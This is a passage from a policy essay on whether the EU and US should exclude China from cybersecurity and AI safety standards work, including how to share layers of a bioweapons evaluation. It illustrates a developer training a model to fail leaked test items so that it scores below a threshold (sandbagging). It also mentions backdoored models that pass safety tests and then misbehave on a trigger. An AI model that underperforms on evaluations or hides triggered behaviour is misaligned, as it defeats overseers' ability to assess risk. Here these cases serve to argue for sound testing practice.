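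DIN also warned of practical confusion where European and international rules on participation differ. Europe often adopts international standards as its own, such as EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. Suppose a Chinese company helps draft a cybersecurity standard at ISO, and CEN then wants to adopt it. CEN would have to decide whether the company had taken part in developing a European standard. If CEN decided that it had, Europe might have to rewrite the text or do without it, but otherwise the ban would be easy to get around.

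The standards bodies have an interest in keeping their members and their control over European standards. They also object to letting ENISA write more technical specifications, which would compete with their work. But the problem of international standards exists regardless of who raises it, and the draft doesn't seem to solve it.

#### China's legal case

DIN says any ban would conflict with the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Van den Bossche is less sure that this agreement covers the draft's restrictions on products and services. He also thinks a violation of its rules against discrimination would be harder to prove, because they allow legitimate regulatory distinctions. He sees much clearer problems under the WTO's general agreements on goods and services, because the draft would shut suppliers out of parts of the market based on where they come from.

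The EU could claim a security exception, but Van den Bossche doubts this would succeed because WTO panels haven't treated political or economic differences between members as an emergency in international relations. He thinks China would probably complain if the EU adopts the proposal in its original form. The EU and China both belong to an alternative appeals arrangement, so a complaint could lead to a binding ruling even though the WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions.

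At the WTO in June 2026, China asked the EU to delete or substantially change the rules on high-risk suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Van den Bossche adds that China has warned of countermeasures against European businesses.

### Whether the standards ban survives

EU governments were uneasy for months about the supplier rules. In May they raised concerns about the framework in a progress report, and Jones Day notes that they wanted greater clarity. On 9 June several telecoms ministers called the rules the most sensitive part of the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

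In late November, Politico reported that the governments had dropped the plan to name risky countries for fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) added that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Kitson (2026) wrote in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* that regulators would now focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban dangerous equipment. Both articles rely on Politico's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

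Neither article mentions the ban on standards work, but the January draft gives some clues about what could happen to it. The draft contains two routes to the ban. The main one starts with naming a country, so it no longer works if the Commission can't name any.

Article 103 provides the other route. If the Commission thinks a particular foreign company's components create a significant risk for at least three EU countries, it can, in exceptional circumstances, ban certain organisations from using them. Paragraph 9 then applies Article 100(4) to that company, including the ban on standards work. The company would have a right to be heard first. This route doesn't depend on naming a country, so the standards ban could still apply to companies such as Huawei even if the governments' change becomes law.

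A ban on named companies would exclude far fewer members than the original draft. Suppose 40 of ETSI's members were controlled from one country and the Commission named two of them. The original draft would have barred all 40 from work on European cybersecurity standards. A ban on named companies would bar only those two and possibly companies they control, so the rest could keep working. They might also put forward the excluded companies' ideas, particularly if they faced pressure like that on Lenovo in 2018.

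The European Parliament must also approve the final law, and some of its members want a tougher approach. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, criticised the governments' decision, arguing that refusing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence. The Parliament could try to restore the country list, and either side could still delete the standards clause.

The reported reason for the change fits the earlier economic argument that retaliation can make exclusion costly even when a standard has weak network effects. EU governments seem to have worried more about Chinese retaliation against their exporters than about incompatible standards. Kitson reported that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the decision.

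### The EU's existing limit on company votes

The EU already has a much milder rule. According to Help Net Security, Regulation 2022/2480 allows only national standards bodies in the EU and its close partners, such as Norway, to make certain decisions. These include whether to accept a Commission request to write a standard and whether to give final approval to a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support EU law).

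The change mattered most at ETSI, where companies can be direct members. A Chinese company in ETSI can still propose text and argue for it, but national bodies such as DIN decide whether to approve a harmonised standard. American and European companies can't vote directly on these decisions either. Nokia, for example, has to persuade a national body to support its view.

| Rule | Whom it affects | What they lose | What they can still do |
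|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft, naming countries | Every company established in or controlled from a named country | All part in European cybersecurity standards | Work at ISO, the IEC and the ITU |
| January 2026 draft, naming companies | Companies the Commission singles out | The same | The same |
| 2022 rule, already in force | All companies, including European ones | Direct votes on certain decisions | Draft, comment and argue |

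The 2022 rule makes it harder for a company to win approval by sending many people or registering many subsidiaries. It probably does little to stop a company from planting a flaw, because that would happen during drafting. The proposed ban would remove a company from drafting as well as from the vote. If the EU mainly fears that a foreign bloc will outvote Europeans on European standards, it has already dealt with much of that problem. The 2022 rule isn't enough to prevent sabotage, but better review might be.

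### Chinese models that outsiders can test

Western testers can assess Chinese models even when the developers have no seat on a Western committee, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the American institute later published an assessment of it. Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI, which signed the safety commitments in South Korea two years earlier.

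This reduces the harm from a split in evaluation standards, because American, British and Chinese laboratories can each run their own tests on the same model. If their results differ, they can exchange methods and test again. The developer doesn't have to submit the model to each laboratory or agree with its standard.

A downloaded model doesn't come with a full account of how its developer made it. A tester can find out whether GLM-5.2 explains how to make a dangerous chemical, but can't reliably work out what data the developer used, which tests it ran before release or which problems it decided not to fix. Only the developer can supply that information. If Western governments want Chinese companies to record it in a comparable form, they need either a shared standard or enough buyers who insist on a Western one.

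Access to models is also uneven. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese laboratories can query them where the companies allow it but can't examine their internals. American testers can study the best Chinese open-weight models much more thoroughly. Keeping Chinese institutes out of the network therefore deprives American testers of relatively little information about Chinese models, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing them openly. If those companies closed their best models, Western institutes would have more need for cooperation from the institutes they now exclude.

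## Which AI safety standards could be shared with a rival

A government could work with a rival on some AI safety standards and without it on others, because some standards reveal much more than others. A blank form on which developers describe their training data reveals almost nothing, while a list of questions about dangerous viruses could reveal a lot. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to decide which standards to share.

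### Where cooperation is riskiest

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI systems everywhere more capable, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could reveal other secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's computer networks may need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, it could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

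Leaks and sabotage were also the main security fears about telecom standards. The two capability risks matter more for AI than for telecom, because knowing how to test a model well can help someone build a better one.

Bucknall and colleagues then considered how far these risks apply to four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main worry about a rival | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or the rival might build in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
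| Protocols, including standards | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States or companies might steer the text to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | The rival might misuse them or plant a back door | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking skills | Testing techniques might improve the rival's own models | More challenging |

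Standards did well in this comparison because they mostly record what the participants already know. Two rivals can agree on which facts a report should contain without teaching each other anything sensitive, as long as they avoid details that bear on national security. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese behaviour at the ITU as an example of steering, but they consider such misuse the exception, and the record at 3GPP supports this view.

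Evaluations are harder to classify. To measure the most a model can do, a tester has to find the instructions and settings that bring out its best work, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve a product. For example, models did much better on many tasks when people told them to "think step by step", and some companies later built that instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased content reveal much less about how to improve a model. Writing test questions together is also less risky than running a joint test, in which each side may need access to the other's models and computers.

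The risk of sharing infrastructure varies just as much. Sharing a cluster of powerful computers with a rival is dangerous, but sharing Inspect or Moonshot, the British and Singaporean software for testing AI models, probably isn't.

These verdicts come from reasoning about each area, not from measuring what rivals learned in past projects. The paper also doesn't estimate the benefits of each kind of cooperation, so cooperating in a risky area might still be worthwhile. Some exchange happens regardless of what governments decide about standards. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country.

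### Separate groups or one group with tiers

The 2024 policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards. The first is the EU and ten countries broadly aligned with the United States, the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. The second is either that group plus China or just the United States and China. The third is the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which had 39 participating members in August 2024.

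The brief rates each group on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely people would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it has.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Examples of suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods |
| US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
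| ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Terminology, standards that let systems work together |

The last row is consistent with the telecom record. If products have to work together, leaving out a large country has large downsides, so a slow committee that includes everyone may be worth the wait. The committee's low score for expertise is fairly easy to improve, because AI safety institutes can advise their national standards bodies or send experts to the drafting groups.

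The medium score for legitimacy in the second row seems generous. Talks between Washington and Beijing would probably be private and exclude most of the world. The brief argues that other countries would still tend to adopt standards backed by the two largest AI powers, but they could do so because of that backing without thinking the standards were written fairly.

The brief predicts that some countries will copy the Seoul group's standards too, because of the institutes' reputation. GSM, the European phone standard, spread from a regional group to most of the world. But foreign operators could buy GSM networks that already worked, and the benefit of adopting a testing method is less obvious.

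Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed a single group with different levels of membership. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, just before the network first met. Core members, those with established institutes, would have full voting rights. Associate members could join working groups and see some shared material, but couldn't vote. Observers, which could include companies, universities and individual experts, would take part only in particular projects.

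China could be an associate under this plan, or the network could invite particular Chinese organisations as observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had already built a safety test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Choosing organisations individually has become more attractive since China launched its counterpart, CnAISDA, in 2025, because the network could invite the Shanghai laboratory and leave out a CnAISDA member that also works for the military industry.

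Associate status would give China more influence than it seems to. Drafting usually shapes a standard more than voting does, so an associate in the right working groups has most of the influence that matters. The core members would keep control mainly by choosing which groups to open to associates. Adan and colleagues suggest starting with temporary groups that each have one narrow task, so that if the cooperation goes badly, it ends when the project does.

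They would share the most sensitive work even less widely than core membership implies. They suggest sharing methods for testing national security risks only among institutes that have secure enough systems and whose countries already exchange intelligence. That would probably exclude some of the network's current members as well as China. But they see little risk in sharing testing software, definitions of AI incidents, or decisions about which models to test and for what.

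The tiered plan adapts more easily than three separate groups, since the network can open one project to China without creating a new forum. But separate groups can each have rules suited to their job, and China may prefer a forum where it isn't a second-class member. The two proposals aren't fully independent, because Oliver Guest co-wrote the tiered plan and mentored the team that wrote the 2024 brief. Their agreement that China should have some role is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the proposals were unconnected.

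### The case for restricting China

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues in detail for writing the tests without China. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, was responding to Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The article proposes that the US government write testing standards with American developers, work with close allies to test Chinese models, publish the results and use them to justify restrictions.

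The evidence about the models is worrying. One DeepSeek model complied with every request the American institute made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that another DeepSeek model, R1, was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the usual rate were 20 percent, for example, it would rise to as much as 30 percent.

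In a joint report with the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI could be worse, because anyone can download a model, modify it and build it into another product under a new name.

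A third argument concerns the standards themselves. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese rule that requires developers to check 4,000 items from each source of training data. If more than 200 of them, or 5 percent, contain "illegal and negative" information, the developer can't use the source. That category includes material the Party finds politically inconvenient. If other countries copied such rules, American companies would have to build a censored model for those countries, censor their main product or leave those markets.

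These arguments make a serious case for exclusion. A safety test could decide whether a Chinese company may sell its models in the West, so the company would have a strong reason to make the test easier, and its government could pressure its experts. Voluntary guidance can also become a requirement for selling. Just Security cites an American guideline on protecting sensitive government information, which later became a condition of defence contracts.

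#### Replies

Most of this evidence concerns Chinese products. If a Chinese model helps with scams, that is a good reason to test Chinese models before banks or hospitals use them, but it doesn't show that a Chinese engineer would spoil a form for reporting test results. The United States spent billions removing Huawei's equipment while Huawei's engineers helped write the 5G standard, so a government can restrict a company's products and still let it contribute to standards.

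American developers would also be helping to write a test that they have to pass, and they could gain a lot from a standard that their own models meet and cheaper Chinese ones don't. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI, and that authorised auditors test everyone's models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) likewise argues that the government should test all models for these dangers and could make access to the American market depend on passing.

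The neutral body would be hard to create. The United States would probably reject one in which China had much influence, and China would reject one run by US allies. The ISO and IEC committee already includes both countries, but it is slow and short of AI expertise. Equal tests for all models don't require a neutral body, because a single government can apply the same test to domestic and foreign companies.

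Another difficulty is that *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would define a trustworthy model partly by whether it aligns with a foreign adversary's ideology. An American buyer may well want to know if a model denies the Tiananmen Square massacre. But a single score that combined political bias with biological risk would have the same defect as the Chinese tests that mix politics with weapons.

Although Wong and Fedasiuk consider Chinese standards a threat, they think Washington should compete inside international organisations rather than work only with like-minded partners. They think leaving these organisations would make the threat worse, because other countries would then have to choose between Chinese and European rules.

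### A test for help with biological weapons

A standard for testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon deals with a highly sensitive subject, but some parts of it would be much riskier to share with a rival than others.

| Layer | What a rival gains by seeing it | What others lose if it is hidden | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting form | Almost nothing | Reports that they can compare | Public, with the rival's help |
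| Statistical method | Very little | A way to tell real differences from luck | Public, with the rival's help |
| Grading rules | Little from general rules, a lot from model answers | Confidence that two laboratories mark alike | General rules public, model answers secret |
| Test items | Dangerous hints and a chance to prepare a model | Outside checks for mistakes | A few trusted testers |
| Results | Clues about which models are most useful to an attacker | Early warning about dangerous models | Summary public, details restricted |
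| Thresholds | A target to stay just below | Knowledge of what a pass means | Public |

The statistical method is harmless to share and can still be useful. Suppose a government worries about any model that can answer more than 35 percent of a certain kind of question. If a model answers 30 out of 100 correctly, the usual calculation puts its true rate plausibly anywhere from 21 to 39 percent, so the test can't tell whether the model is above the limit. If it answers 120 out of 400 correctly, the range shrinks to between 25.5 and 34.5 percent, entirely below the limit. A Chinese statistician could point out that the first test was too short without seeing the questions. The American institute already publishes work of this kind, including a report announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

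Grading rules have to be separated into general rules and marking guides for particular questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same criteria for every model and checking automatic grading against human judgement. These general rules are safe to publish, even for biology. But a marking guide for a particular question may contain the correct answer, which would make it at least as dangerous as the question.

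Test items need the most protection, partly because they may reveal which problems experts consider hardest for an attacker to overcome. Developers might also train their models on the items to cheat, which in a test for dangerous abilities means scoring lower rather than higher.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 test questions, but its developer obtains 50 of the questions and trains the model to fail them. The model will then answer none of the leaked questions and about 30 of the others, so its score of 30 percent falls below the 35 percent limit. A tester who had kept a separate set of questions secret would see the model score about 60 percent on that set and notice the gap. Testers therefore have a reason to hide questions from every developer, including domestic ones.

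A model can be tested without its developer seeing the questions in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new American programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is open to any organisation or person that accepts its terms. However, if a tester sends questions to a company's servers, the company might record them. With open-weight models, the tester can prevent this by running the model on a private computer. American testers can therefore keep their questions secret from most Chinese developers more easily than Chinese testers can keep theirs from the leading American ones.

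When test questions are secret, fewer people can spot mistakes in them, as with secret ciphers. If the answer key is wrong for 10 questions out of 100, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, and outsiders can't find out why. Trusted institutes in several countries could check each other's questions, as long as the group stayed small.

Testers should also be careful about sharing the techniques that bring out a model's best performance, because a developer could use them to build a more dangerous model. General advice seems safe to share, and the network's guide includes a section of it. Testers could withhold the specific techniques that work best on dangerous biology.

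#### Results and thresholds

Test results that help a customer choose a model can also help someone with bad intentions, as Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) point out in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft standard from NIST. A public report could therefore give a model's overall score and its uncertainty, but not say which questions the model answered well. Adan and colleagues add that companies may be less willing to let a government test their models if it shares the results widely.

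Delaying the release of test results can also do harm. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the American institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Anyone could download the model in the meantime, so secrecy only kept defenders from learning about its weaknesses, without stopping attackers from using it.

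Thresholds are mostly a matter of values. Adan and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of risk out of the network's work for that reason, and the 2024 brief assigns thresholds to like-minded countries. Rivals could disagree about thresholds and still share the rest of a standard. If one government sets the limit at 35 percent and another at 50, a model that scores 40 fails in the first country and passes in the second, but both governments can use the same test and understand the result.

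Hiding a threshold causes more trouble. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that allies who can't see Washington's criteria for testing advanced models can't be sure the administration won't change them at will. A developer whose model scores 34 percent also can't tell whether it needs stronger safeguards. Publishing the threshold lets a dishonest developer aim just below it, but keeping the test questions secret makes that harder.

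### Who can comment on NIST's drafts

NIST's work on AI standards already follows much of this pattern. In July 2026 it published the draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, which has templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The draft doesn't cover complete AI systems, such as a chatbot with filters that block some of its answers, because NIST thinks the methods for documenting them are less mature. NIST took comments by email until 16 September and said it might use later comments in its other standards work.

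The American government is preparing to submit its own documentation standard to the ISO and IEC group on AI, where China, its main rival, is a full voting member. NIST plans to revise the draft and then send it to the committee that represents the United States in that group. If the committee proposes the project and the group accepts it, the usual process of comments and votes begins. NIST expects to contribute heavily but to be one of many participants.

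The matching draft on testing is further behind and was still an outline on NIST's status page, updated on 30 July 2026. NIST (2025) had asked for comments on the outline by 12 September 2025. The planned standard will give organisations a general approach to testing and won't prescribe particular methods, so it probably won't specify how many attempts a model gets at each question.

Other drafts go into more detail. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a four-stage method for designing a test to suit an organisation's needs, and comments are open until 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* took comments until 31 March 2026 on the American draft that the international network's guide draws on. The guide still cited the draft version in July. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), comments closed in March 2025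 on the second public draft of an older document about how developers should manage the risk of misuse. The draft on uplift is still open for comments.

NIST invited all stakeholders to comment on the two testing drafts and set no nationality requirement, so a laboratory in Beijing could have emailed suggestions. Commenting gives a rival much less influence than a place in a drafting group, because NIST decides which suggestions to use and doesn't need the commenters' agreement. Accepting comments is also fairly safe, because those on the documentation draft become part of the public record, so others can find out who asked for a suspicious change.

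### How far the telecom lessons carry over

AI safety standards differ from telecom standards in at least four ways that matter for exclusion.

First, AI models don't need a common safety standard to work. Excluding a rival therefore does less harm, but the resulting split could last longer. China's users got late and fairly weak service from its separate 3G standard, which gave China a good reason to return to a common one. A separate Chinese form for describing AI models wouldn't inconvenience users in this way, so it could survive for decades even if no one abroad used it.

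Some third countries might adopt a separate Chinese standard even if China helped write the Western one. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. A government that buys Chinese data centres and models because they are cheap may accept the Chinese standards that come with them.

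Governments also write more of the standards for testing AI than they did for mobile phones, which creates reasons both for and against sharing those standards with a rival. Governments know things about weapons that companies don't, and they can't discuss all of them with a rival. An informal group of government institutes may also lack the voting caps and other rules that limit a powerful member at 3GPP. But outsiders have good reason to distrust a government that asks them to accept a secret method, especially after the NSA sabotaged a random-number generator. Companies in 3GPP at least work alongside competitors who will object.

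AI models can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer, a problem with no close equivalent in 5G. A phone that passes a thorough connection test can almost always connect to a network. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a sabotaged AI model can pass leading safety tests and still misbehave when it receives a very specific input. These risks strengthen the case for secret test questions and for demanding records of how a developer built a model. They do little to justify excluding a rival from the public layers of a standard, since American companies can also train their models to pass known tests.

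Harm from AI crosses borders, and of the differences between AI and telecom, this one weighs most heavily against excluding rivals. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, notes that open-weight models expose the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. According to the House committees, someone can strip those safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Americans would therefore benefit if Chinese laboratories ran good tests before releasing a model, even if the tests also helped those laboratories in other ways.

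In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its Cold War rival, basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. Reporting forms and statistical methods for AI tests can also be shared without revealing sensitive information. Detailed biological questions can't, and because the harm from a leak would cross borders, the shared interest in avoiding harm is a reason to keep them secret.

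Sharing some standards with a rival would have both benefits and risks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common methods for preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while each country keeps its own security arrangements private. The United States would be safer if criminals couldn't steal a dangerous model from a Chinese company that had chosen not to release it. But the same protection would make the model harder for American spies to steal, so Washington might hesitate to offer it.
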